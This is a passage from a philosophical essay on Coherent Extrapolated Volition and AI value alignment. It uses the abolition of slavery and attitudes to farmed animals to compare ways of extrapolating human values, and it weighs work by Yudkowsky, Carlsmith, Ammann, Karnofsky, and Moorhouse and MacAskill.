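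Plain extrapolation has the advantage that it doesn't require anyone to settle disputed history. The designers would not have to know whether testimony or national pride turned Britain against slavery, and they could not dismiss opinions they dislike as products of bad influences.

It is less clear that plain extrapolation would have ended slavery. Readers of Goetz's *Value evolution* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, disagreed about a similar question. One argued that American slavery depended on false beliefs, so better information would have been enough to remove support for it from people's extrapolated values. This reader's evidence was that slavery's defenders put so much effort into bad arguments. Another replied that burning witches required a false belief, because there are no witches, whereas slavery required only that white people did not much care about black people. False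 beliefs made that indifference easier, but they can also lead people to care. If there is no God, for instance, an abolitionist who opposed slavery because all people are God's children would lose that reason once fully informed.

The second reader seems closer to the truth. Information could have changed the minds of people who believed that slaves were content, but not the minds of planters who thought it didn't matter whether slaves were content.

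Reasoning can also stall. Suppose the case against slavery has three steps, and the planter who later inherits the brewery has to accept all three to change his mind. While he depends on his estate, he accepts one good argument in ten. If he judges each step separately, his chance of accepting all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Once he owns the brewery, he accepts eight in ten, and his chance rises to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. More time before he inherits won't help if he keeps judging arguments the same way, and thinking faster may just lead him to objections sooner.

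The main drawback of plain extrapolation is that some good reasons may persuade only people whose circumstances have already changed. If that is true of us, the procedure will miss the moral errors we have the strongest motives to overlook.

CEV's clause about the people we wish we were is a partial remedy. A planter who believes that money should never sway a judge, and wishes he were fairer, would want the AI to discount the influence of his income, just as Fred would want it to discount his hatred. But the clause helps only with faults that people want to lose. A planter who admires loyalty to his own class, and wishes he had more of it, might defend slavery more firmly after extrapolation.

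Another remedy is to change people's circumstances within the extrapolation. Yudkowsky imagines finding out what someone would think after growing up for fifty more years, and their circumstances could change a lot in that time. The designers could give their model of the planter a brewery, but they could also give him shares in the rival sugar company, which would turn him against slavery while making him a worse judge of arguments. To choose the brewery, they need a view about which changes in circumstances improve people's judgement, so they can no longer treat the causes of moral views as irrelevant.

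### Sorting the influences first

If the origins of people's values are instead evidence of how reliable those values are, the designers could use filtered extrapolation. They would first identify what led people to their values. The extrapolation would then reproduce influences that inform people or remove bias, and leave out those that spread views regardless of merit. It would also give less weight to values that people hold because something distorted their judgement, without adopting the opposite values.

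Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe several places where a debunking explanation could affect such a procedure. They are concerned with explanations that appeal to natural selection, but historical explanations could enter at the same places. Imagine a council that has to decide about slavery in 1800:

- The explanation could change the opinions that go into the decision, if members learn where their views came from and revise them.
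- It could change whose opinions count. The council might exclude members whose views rest entirely on prejudice, or admit the slaves if only prejudice had kept them out.
- It could cast doubt on the method of deciding, such as a rule that gives more votes to people with more property.
- It could limit the results, so that the council may not keep anyone enslaved however its members vote.

Plain extrapolation already allows members to change their opinions when they learn how they came to hold them, because that history is information too. As Dale and Saad note, people might prefer to take debunking arguments into account. If everyone drew the right lesson from the history of their views, plain and filtered extrapolation might produce the same result. But filtered extrapolation leaves the designers to draw that lesson, while plain extrapolation leaves it to the people whose views are in question.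 A planter who learns that his income explains his opinion may reply that he would have held it anyway.

The filter's main drawback is that its designers need a standard for sorting influences. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, find the same difficulty in attempts by economists and others to "launder" preferences. Some attempts ignore choices made under conditions such as addiction, and some rely on what people would choose with full information. But someone has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions spoil a choice. A list of preferences isn't enough to settle those questions, because the answers depend on views about what is good for people. A planter designing the filter might classify Quaker zeal and pictures of slave ships as distortions, and treat long experience of running an estate as a source of knowledge.

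Yudkowsky discusses a version of this problem in answering how an AI could find the wisest wishes. He says the AI can learn what "wiser" means only from people's own judgements of wisdom. Asking how they would define wisdom if they were wiser would be circular, but the AI can ask how they would define it if they knew more and thought faster, extrapolate towards that definition, and then ask again. The result may still depend on the starting point. A planter's first idea of wisdom might include accepting one's place in society, and it is hard to say whether he and an abolitionist would end up with the same definition after many rounds.

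Yudkowsky also suggests a way to choose rules without favouring one's own side. He imagines terrorists who are writing a superintelligent program and want to avoid ruining the future. They would reject advice to adopt his values, so he asks what more general advice he would give them, and resolves to follow it himself. An abolitionist and a planter could each tell the other to discount opinions that people have a financial motive to hold, and to check reports against independent witnesses. Those two rules would remove a good deal of support for slavery. But the abolitionist couldn't expect the planter to accept a rule that discounts any opinion ranking Africans below Europeans. The neutral rules improve people's judgement of evidence but don't settle whose suffering matters. Blunden and Lane found the same gap in Anderson's account of bias.

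A filter can also remove too much. Dale and Saad consider an AI that learns to reject favouritism towards our own species because it comes from tribal tendencies. The AI might then reject other beliefs with the same origin, perhaps including warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. They argue that hiding debunking arguments from the AI would not solve this, because a capable system would probably come across them later and might change its values then.

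### Attitudes to farmed animals

Many people today think it wrong to be cruel to animals but acceptable to raise and kill them for meat. Plain extrapolation would start from both attitudes. It would give people information about how farmed animals live, what scientists know about their pain, and how well people can eat without meat. It would also make them aware of inconsistencies, such as the one between how people treat dogs and how they treat pigs.

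Both procedures would probably condemn the worst farms, because most people already disapprove of cruelty and some don't know what happens there. The procedures are more likely to differ over killing animals that have lived well. People could remove the inconsistency in how they treat pigs and dogs by giving up pork or by deciding that dogs matter less than they had thought. In plain extrapolation, they would make that choice while still enjoying meat and living among people who eat it, so their reasoning could stop at that point, as the planter's did.

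Designers using filtered extrapolation would first ask why people find it acceptable to kill animals for food. Part of the explanation may be that people like the taste of meat, and that farms and slaughterhouses are out of sight. Dale and Saad cite Jaquet's argument that favouritism towards our own species comes from tribal tendencies, which would give us reason to distrust it. The designers might also reproduce an influence that removes bias, for instance by asking what people would think after years of eating meat that tasted the same and cost no more but came from no animal. Like the planter with his brewery, these people would have less to lose by changing their minds.

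Invented figures can show how much an extrapolation depends on which influences it keeps. Suppose 100 people have learned the facts and thought carefully, and 60 of them accept killing animals for food while 40 oppose it. Of the 60, 45 accept it only because they like meat, and would oppose it if they had never tasted any. Of the 40, 10 oppose it only because they grew up with pets, and would otherwise accept it.

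| Influences the designers remove | Accept killing animals for food | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| Taste for meat | 15 | 85 |
| Growing up with pets | 70 | 30 |
| Both | 25 | 75 |

Plain extrapolation gives the result in the top row. With the same people and facts, a filter can give any of the other results.

The designers would have to defend whichever row they chose. The pleasure of eating meat is a benefit that someone might reasonably weigh against the harm to animals, so its influence isn't necessarily a distortion. It is one if it makes people misjudge the harm, and the designers could test for this by checking whether meat-eaters are too easily persuaded that pigs feel little pain. Growing up with a dog may teach someone what an animal can feel, or it may only make her fond of dogs. If it teaches her something true, removing its influence makes her judgement worse.

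Yudkowsky bases CEV on the wishes of the humans who exist when it starts, so animals have no say. Those humans, once extrapolated, would decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. A hen's suffering therefore counts only to the extent that people would come to care about it. Dale and Saad suggest that if a debunking argument discredits our favouritism towards humans, it could support respecting animals regardless of what the group prefers.

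That could mean including animals' own wishes in the extrapolation, but it is hard to say what a hen would want if she knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky raises a similar difficulty about infants, whose minds might never become anything like an adult human's if extrapolated on their own. The designers could more easily forbid certain results, such as permanent confinement in cages, but they would then be overruling the extrapolation with their own moral judgement. If they are right about the hens, that is a reason to do it, but the planters would have been equally confident in overruling a result that freed their slaves.

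### Goetz's challenge

Goetz attacks an assumption behind all such proposals. He says CEV seems attractive because people believe that morality has improved, that reflection improved it, and that the improvement brings our values closer to an equilibrium that further reflection would not change. He argues that nobody can have evidence for the first belief, and that the evidence is against the other two.

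He reasons that if we have evidence that morality improved, we could have had evidence that it got worse if history had gone differently. He challenges readers to describe such a history, in which a whole society believes for a century that its ancestors had better values but doesn't adopt them. He thinks this can't happen, because a society that judged the old values better would already hold them.

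One reader replied that the same argument would show that we have no evidence that knowledge has grown, since no society keeps its own opinions while thinking its ancestors' were truer. The reader then described an exception, in which archaeologists find the remains of an advanced civilisation from 8,000 years ago but none of its books. We would conclude that its people knew things we don't, and that some of our beliefs are false, without knowing which. Similarly, we might discover that our distant ancestors were much kinder and happier than we are in similar circumstances, and infer that they had better values. Another reader mentioned the long tradition of admiring Sparta, in which people have wished they cared as much about courage and discipline as the Spartans did, but have gone on caring less.

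These replies show that Goetz's argument is too strong, but they don't show that morality has improved. We can test knowledge by predicting eclipses, but the inference about kind and happy ancestors relies on a moral assumption, which most people would grant, that kindness and happiness are signs of good values.

Goetz uses history to argue that reflection did not change our values. He claims that people adopt a moral advance when it benefits those in power, and gives American slavery as an example. The North had a short growing season, so its farmers found it cheaper to hire workers when they needed them than to keep slaves all year. The Civil War came just as farm machinery was making slavery uneconomical. He thinks that if the war had come fifteen years later, the South would have given up slavery on its own.

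Several readers thought this history was badly wrong. One pointed out that machines did not pick most cotton until the middle of the twentieth century. Factories can use workers all year round, so if the growing season was what mattered, the industrial North should have wanted slaves. Another noted that Britain abolished slavery in its tropical colonies in 1833, and France in 1848, before the United States did. When a reader offered to refute him with a single moral choice that required sacrifice, Goetz answered that his claim did not have to be literally true and would still matter if it were 80 per cent true. That is fair, but the claim seems to fail for his main example.

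Even if Goetz were right about the power of economic interests, this would be a stronger objection to plain extrapolation than to filtered extrapolation. If reflection alone has rarely changed anyone's values, an AI that models only reflection will probably find few changes to make. Filtered extrapolation can also include economic changes that improve people's judgement.

Goetz also argues that values are moving away from equilibrium, because culture has been changing faster and faster and each new discovery gives people more to reconsider. A superintelligent AI would make discoveries too, so its conclusions would keep shifting. One reader objected that CEV takes the values people have now and adjusts them only as they would want, rather than trying to predict what they will value in the future.

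The objection fits what Yudkowsky wrote. When someone asked him whether the AI would look for trends in the values of past and present humans, he said he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. The acceleration of cultural change therefore doesn't refute CEV. But Yudkowsky also wants to model how people would grow up together, and that process might not settle any more than real history has. To allow for this, he has the AI act only where the extrapolation gives a fairly definite answer. If Goetz is right that values do not converge, CEV would give few answers.

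### Which changes in people's values an AI should respect

Paul Christiano, one of Goetz's readers, asked whether a person can prefer some ways of changing his values to others, a question later writers have taken further. Someone might welcome a change that came from long thought, for example, but reject one that an enemy had caused. A person with such preferences could judge past changes in the same way. Goetz answered that anyone who wants his values to change must already have conflicting values, like a man who wants to eat less and also wants to eat. Another reader distinguished wanting a particular change from wanting change to come about by particular means. Someone who wholeheartedly wanted to eat more fish would already be doing so, but he can consistently want to eat whatever good nutritional studies turn out to recommend.

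In *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of posts, Ammann applies this idea to AI systems that interact with real people. She starts from the claims that human values are malleable and that AI systems are increasingly able to influence them. Because some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, she argues that an AI should avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. She also makes this argument in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023).

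Legitimacy here depends on how a change came about, not on whether the new values are good. In one of Ammann's examples, a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz, spends weeks listening to it and comes to love it. A woman comes to love jazz after joining a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to instill that love in its members. Ammann suggests that the main difference is how far each person directed the process and could have stopped or changed it. She is less sure about someone who comes to love jazz through videos that an algorithm keeps recommending.

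The history of slavery shows both the value of this approach and a gap in it. An AI that faithfully served British planters in 1740 might have made their estates so secure that no slave could escape or rebel. Without changing anyone's values, it would have prevented the resistance that later helped to change them. Ammann's standard gives a reason to object to that. But resistance also works by putting pressure on people who have not chosen it, so a planter who changed his mind after a revolt did not direct the process. And while self-direction protects the planter from manipulation, if he takes thirty years to reflect, his slaves remain enslaved in the meantime. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education, where people also shape the values of others who haven't agreed to it.

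Edelman and colleagues think part of the difficulty is how AI researchers represent values. Many methods treat values as preferences, which record that a person ranks one thing above another but not why. The rejection of slavery then looks as arbitrary as a change of fashion. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which also record what a value is for and how it relates to other values. They hope these models will help to distinguish changes that people would endorse on reflection from those caused by pressure or manipulation.

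They suggest judging whether one value improves on another by checking whether it corrects an error or omission in the earlier one. A new value might also resolve a conflict between two old ones. Someone torn between honesty and tact, for instance, might find that respect for the other person explains when each should come first. The rejection of slavery seems to correct an omission, since Britons who prized their own liberty had left Africans out. A planter would deny that this was an omission, so the test depends on already accepting that Africans had the same claim to liberty. It could still help someone who accepts this but hasn't noticed what follows.

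One method they describe, from an earlier study by Klingefjord and colleagues, leaves such judgements to the participants. A language model interviewed people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some first said that the girl shouldn't have an abortion because of what the Bible says, but later talked about helping her to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in a given situation would become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a "moral graph", from which they could work out which values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

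The interviews improve on a simple poll because they can get past slogans. But the participants may have been following the model's suggestions, and Edelman and colleagues list distinguishing moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an unsolved problem. The graph also depends on who takes part. A representative sample of free Britons in 1740 might have considered it wise to move from sympathy for the captives to respect for property, and 89 per cent of them might have found the process fair. Interviewing the captives as well would have changed the graph, but the researchers would first have had to decide that the captives' judgements counted.

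## Whether the result of an extrapolation deserves trust

Suppose someone had extrapolated British values in 1740, and the result condemned the slave trade. A planter could have asked what led to that verdict, and whether the procedure would have condemned the trade even if the trade were not wrong. An extrapolation is another way of arriving at a moral view, so its designers can choose carefully which influences to keep and still not know whether to believe the result.

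The reply to the planter depends on whether we take an extrapolation's result to be evidence of what is right or to determine it. If the result is evidence, the slave trade was right or wrong whatever any extrapolation concluded, and the procedure is a way to find out which. If the result determines what is right, an answer is right because the right procedure produces it.

Yudkowsky's paper proposing CEV fits both readings. He writes that all he can do is take the reply he would give if he knew more, thought faster and so on, "and call it the right answer", which suggests that the procedure makes the answer right. But he also says that if some moral reasoning is so self-evident that any open-minded person would have to accept it, the extrapolation would find it. He doubts that such reasoning exists, and expects that people will have to answer many moral questions by making a decision.

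### Answers we can follow and answers we can't

If the output is evidence, it matters a great deal whether people can follow the reasons for it. Yudkowsky's rough measure of this, "distance", combines how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now with how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, the person would readily agree once it was explained. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find it "blankly incomprehensible", which is different from finding it outrageous. A planter in 1740 would have been outraged by a demand to free his slaves, but he would have understood it.

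This measure combines how reliable the steps are with how easy they are to follow, and a result can do well on one and badly on the other. A long calculation may consist entirely of reliable steps and still be too much for anyone to follow, while a shaky guess can be very easy to explain. The reliability of the steps matters more to someone who wants to know whether an answer is true.

An extrapolation that goes only a short way beyond people's current views is much like Kekulé's dream, because people can check the result without relying on how it was found. Suppose an AI points out to a merchant that he prizes his own liberty and has no good reason to deny it to Africans. He can examine that argument himself, and it is as good as it would have been in a pamphlet, even if the AI found it through a programming error.

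Medium distance is more worrying because the AI would be the teacher. A system that can predict how someone's values will develop can presumably also predict which arguments, including bad ones, will persuade him. Like the brewer, he could test whether he notices the bad ones. He could also ask for an equally skilled case for the opposite conclusion and see whether that convinces him too.

When an extrapolation ends far from a person's current views, that person cannot examine the result directly. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest might have had to take our word for it, and his only evidence would have been how reliable we are.

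That evidence may not justify much confidence in the result. Suppose an AI reports that our distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake (Yudkowsky's example), for reasons nobody alive can understand. Suppose also the extrapolation gets nine in ten yes-or-no questions right, whether the true answer is yes or no, and a reader gave the claim a probability of 1 in 100 before she heard the result. Her odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, so she should now be about 8 per cent confident.

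That seems sensible for cheesecake. But a Briton in 1740 might also have put the probability that the slave trade was a great crime at 1 in 100, and the same calculation would have raised it only to 8 per cent. The extrapolation would have had to be right more than 99 times in 100 to bring him past even odds. His starting figure came from the upbringing that the extrapolation was meant to correct, so any reason to think his upbringing had misled him was also a reason to trust that figure less.

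It also seems hard to establish that an extrapolation is right nine times in ten. The designers could test it on a question we think we can answer, by giving it the values of Britons in 1740 and seeing whether it condemns the slave trade. They would have to assume that the trade was wrong, and few people would object to that. But an AI trained on modern writing would already have encountered the modern verdict thousands of times. And if the designers kept adjusting the procedure until it passed, the result would mostly reflect what they already believed.

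Even if an extrapolation procedure passed a test fairly, it would have succeeded only at medium distance, and nobody has correct answers to check it against at long distance. Yudkowsky remarks that calling something an extrapolation of Fred's wishes doesn't make it one, and imagines a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Fred would soon notice the mistake at short distance, but at long distance the wishes of a very wise Fred and the movements of a plant might look equally baffling to him.

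Yudkowsky responds by giving our far-off selves' warnings more weight than their instructions. An 80 per cent chance that those selves would value cheesecake hugely might be no reason to fill people's lives with it now, but it would probably be a reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Steering towards one narrow set of futures closes off far more options than ruling one out, so a mistaken instruction usually does more harm than a mistaken warning.

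The rule is attractive, but its result depends on how one describes the options. Both sides of the dispute over the slave trade can phrase their demand as a warning, either to merchants ("stop the slave trade") or to Parliament ("leave the merchants' property alone"). Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky demotes his rules about how much agreement the AI needs before it acts, including this one, because they might make it too hard to replace the designers' first attempt with something better.

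He is stricter about people. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to serve Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. His reasons are that we predict one another too unreliably and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. He thinks an AI needs different precautions. But an AI's designers are people, and if they can't check its long-distance answers, the same reasons for restraint seem to apply when they decide whether to let it act on those answers.

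### When the procedure makes the answer right

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the other reading, which he calls "idealizing subjectivism". On this view, something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealization, such as acquiring full information. Without the words "and because", the definition would also fit the view that the process only helps people recognise a value that was already there.

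With those words included, the context of discovery and the context of justification coincide. A lottery ticket wins because its number came out of the drum, so it makes no sense to ask whether the drum reliably identifies the winning ticket, though we can still ask whether someone rigged the draw. Similarly, an AI could make mistakes in carrying out the right procedure, but if it followed the procedure properly, its answer could not be wrong.

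People normally distrust an orator who could have convinced them of anything because his success has no connection with the truth. Carlsmith points out that the idealizing subjectivist can't call the orator's influence off-track for this reason, since there is no separate truth for his success to be connected with. Besides, people who become attached to the town they grew up in would have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there, yet few of them regard that as a reason to stop caring about their own.

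So the planter's question about reliability becomes a question about which procedure to use. Carlsmith gives cases in which that choice decides the answer. Suppose a certain novel turns most of its readers into egoists. It contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. You think of yourself as an altruist, but you learn that it would convert you too. The novel may brainwash people, or it may show them something they had missed. After reading it, you would say that it showed you something, but you would expect to say that in either case. Selfishness is right for you if the procedure includes reading the novel and wrong if it doesn't.

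Full information is the natural candidate for a procedure chosen without consulting anyone's attitudes, but it may not give a single result, because someone who eventually reads every book may end up with different values depending on which he read first. Facts also don't tell him how to resolve a conflict between two things he values for their own sake. A fully informed being would also be very unlike him. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of reflected light and insists that filling it with happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but can't explain why in terms that today's Carlsmith would understand. So when an extrapolation goes far from its starting point, the second reading has its own version of the problem with the potted plant.

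Another option is to use whatever procedure the person now favours. Many people have no settled view about this, and a group that disagrees about which voting method is best can't settle the question by using the best one. A settled view may also be a poor one. A planter, for instance, might think that the way to reflect on slavery is to talk it over with other planters. All his other views would then be judged by a procedure he had chosen without having to examine that choice.

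Asking which procedure someone would favour after idealization is circular, like asking how people would define wisdom if they were wiser. We could instead require that people approve of the procedure after going through it, but Carlsmith thinks this test is far too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably be grateful for having been shown what matters.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to the same final procedure or to different ones, each of which approves of itself. If they lead to different ones, he suggests, the AI could survey the alternatives to see whether one is obviously best. But the AI would need a standard of "best", and the rival procedures disagree about that standard.

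The damage is limited, because rival procedures need not disagree about everything. Carlsmith says that hardly any of his possible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so eating bricks would be a mistake by almost any of their standards. Where they disagree, he thinks a person has to choose instead of waiting for a hypothetical self to choose for him. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self. The philosopher Alex Horne similarly argues that our actual self is completely free to choose which ideal self to give authority to.

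This freedom is appealing when someone is choosing how to live, but much less so when other people bear the consequences. A planter could choose the ideal self who keeps his slaves. Carlsmith accepts that, on a subjectivist view, someone could consistently want as much suffering as possible and be making no mistake by his own standards. The slaves could still resist such a planter, and the rest of us could help them, but none of us could truthfully tell him that he had misjudged his own values. CEV cannot leave each person to choose either, because it produces a single result for everybody, so somebody has to pick the first procedure on behalf of people who would have picked different ones.

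### Trusting a change or trusting its cause

Someone who doubts that morality is objective may still want to distinguish better moral changes from worse ones. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky calls himself a "moral quasi-realist". He thinks morality is not objective, but he cares what a future self who had learned and reflected more would think of his choices. He compares this to taste in art, which he considers subjective, though he would mildly like to improve his own. By "moral progress" he means whichever changes his reader considers progress, for any good reason, rather than whatever changes happen to come next. He expects most readers to include the growing acceptance of homosexuality.

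In the LessWrong thread *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, a commenter who is also a quasi-realist worried that Karnofsky was conflating a future self who had reflected more with one who had been taken in by propaganda. The commenter thought that a person can usually count on their future self having reflected more, but that a society can't, because even a random walk in moral views looks like progress to the people at its end.

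The commenter offered an admittedly improvised model in which moral ideas spread partly because they sound good and are pleasant to believe, and partly because they help people solve practical problems, make people happier or lead them to have more children. How an idea sounded mattered much less than its practical effects in poor farming villages, but it matters much more in rich societies. If that is roughly how opinion changes, future societies will hold views that are better than ours in some ways and worse in others, and we shouldn't defer to them.

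Karnofsky replied that he had not called today's society better overall or promised to defer to whatever his future self thought. He calls a change progress if he endorses it and would like to get ahead of more changes like it. The commenter answered that an untrustworthy process can produce a good change and may then produce bad ones. This often happens when people pursue a stand-in for what they want, which is known as Goodhart's curse. A school that wants its pupils to learn may at first raise test scores by teaching better, and later by drilling pupils on the test.

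The commenter had no example of a moral change that had gone wrong in this way, but one is easy to construct. Suppose a society has 100 rules that sound unkind. Eighty, including the laws that uphold slavery, do more harm than good. The other 20, such as a quarantine that keeps sailors from their families, do more good than harm. People repeal rules because they sound unkind, and they tend to repeal the harmful ones first because those who suffer under them are complaining too. After 80 repeals, they have removed 75 harmful rules and 5 useful ones, so about 94 per cent of the changes were improvements. But 15 of the 20 remaining rules are useful, so if people carry on in the same way, three-quarters of the remaining changes will make things worse.

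Karnofsky is right that people in this society can call the end of slavery progress, because they have good reasons to welcome it that don't depend on what caused the change. But his phrase about more changes "like" it is ambiguous. If they look for changes with the same cause, they will abolish the quarantine. They will probably keep it if they look instead for changes supported by the same kind of reasons, because they will then ask whom the quarantine harms and whom it protects. After generations of choosing ideas because they sound kind, however, they may no longer be good at asking this. They would endorse the repeal of the quarantine as sincerely as they endorsed the repeal of slavery, so their endorsement can't be the only check.

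The commenter would defer only to processes that deserve trust, and would move strongly towards any conclusion such a process reached. That is sound advice for answers nobody can check. But the commenter is unsure which processes deserve trust, and what caused past changes such as the acceptance of homosexuality. We might trust a process because of its results, but then someone has to judge which results were good, much as Karnofsky does. Or we might trust it because of features such as a lack of bias, but Anderson's similar test turned out to require moral premises.

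The exchange is relevant to the clause of CEV in which people grow up together. If the commenter is right that a society's opinions deserve less trust than one person's reflection, this clause could select ideas for how they sound. Leaving it out would also have a drawback, since many Britons learned what the slave trade was like only because other people told them.

### Whether reflection would converge

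The choice of procedure would matter much less if every reasonable procedure gave the same result. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would both reach the correct view of what makes the future good and be moved to act on it. Their standard is demanding because they believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible.

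The essay gives little weight to how much people already agree. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and agreement about them may disappear once people have plenty and turn to what they want for its own sake. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, when its president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The essay also lists the countries that abolished slavery under British pressure. Finally, few people have reflected very much, so views that are close now may move far apart with more reflection, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

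Nor do they expect past moral progress to continue by itself. They offer three rival explanations of why opinion in so many countries has moved towards liberal and democratic values:

- It may have been a single wave that could easily have been different. If China had had the industrial revolution, for instance, modern values might be less individualistic.
- Industrial and post-industrial economies may favour liberal values, perhaps because societies that hold them grow richer.
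- Global trade and the fear of war may have given countries a reason to conform.

None of these causes would keep improving people's views if AI made human labour economically worthless. Even protest by the wronged, which has helped many groups, might stop working, because engineers might design digital minds that never complain.

The essay presents these explanations as possibilities and doesn't try to establish which is true. That is enough to show that past agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, which is the essay's purpose, but not that reflection had no part in the trend.

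The essay makes another assumption about causes when it describes reflection as "an at least partially random walk". The randomness matters less than whether anything pulls people's views together. Suppose two people start with the same view, represented by a point on a line, and each repeatedly moves one unit left or right at random. They will typically be about 14 units apart after 100 steps and 28 after 400. Now suppose that before each step, each person moves a tenth of the way back towards a common point. This shrinks the average squared distance from that point to 81 per cent of what it was, and the random step then adds 1, so it settles at about 5.3. The average squared distance between the two people settles at twice that, about 10.5, so they will typically be only about 3 units apart, however long they reflect.

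Moorhouse and MacAskill also say that very different beings would agree only if something about the world led them towards the correct view. The arguments for that view might be much stronger than those for its rivals, or having a good experience might incline a person to believe that it is good. If there are no moral truths independent of our attitudes, they see little that could do this. Two people could both believe that only happiness matters and still disagree about which experiences are happiest and how best to produce them. If there are such truths, people are more likely to agree, but the correct view may be so strange that they don't want to act on it, or even to learn it.

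People who reflect could also converge on a mistaken view because they share a bias. On the first reading of an extrapolation's output, then, agreement among extrapolated people is good evidence only if their shared nature or culture doesn't explain it. Forethought's essay distinguishes a future in which humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs from one in which many humans, aliens and AIs would all agree. Evolution could explain agreement among humans alone, but it would less easily explain the wider agreement, unless the AIs had simply learned their values from us.

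On the second reading, a shared human bias would be harmless, or would not count as a bias, because there would be nothing for it to distort. Convergence would only have to be wide enough that the choice of procedure made little difference, and would not have to reach the narrow target that Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind. People who never agreed on which experiences are best could still all rule out a future in which some of them owned the others.
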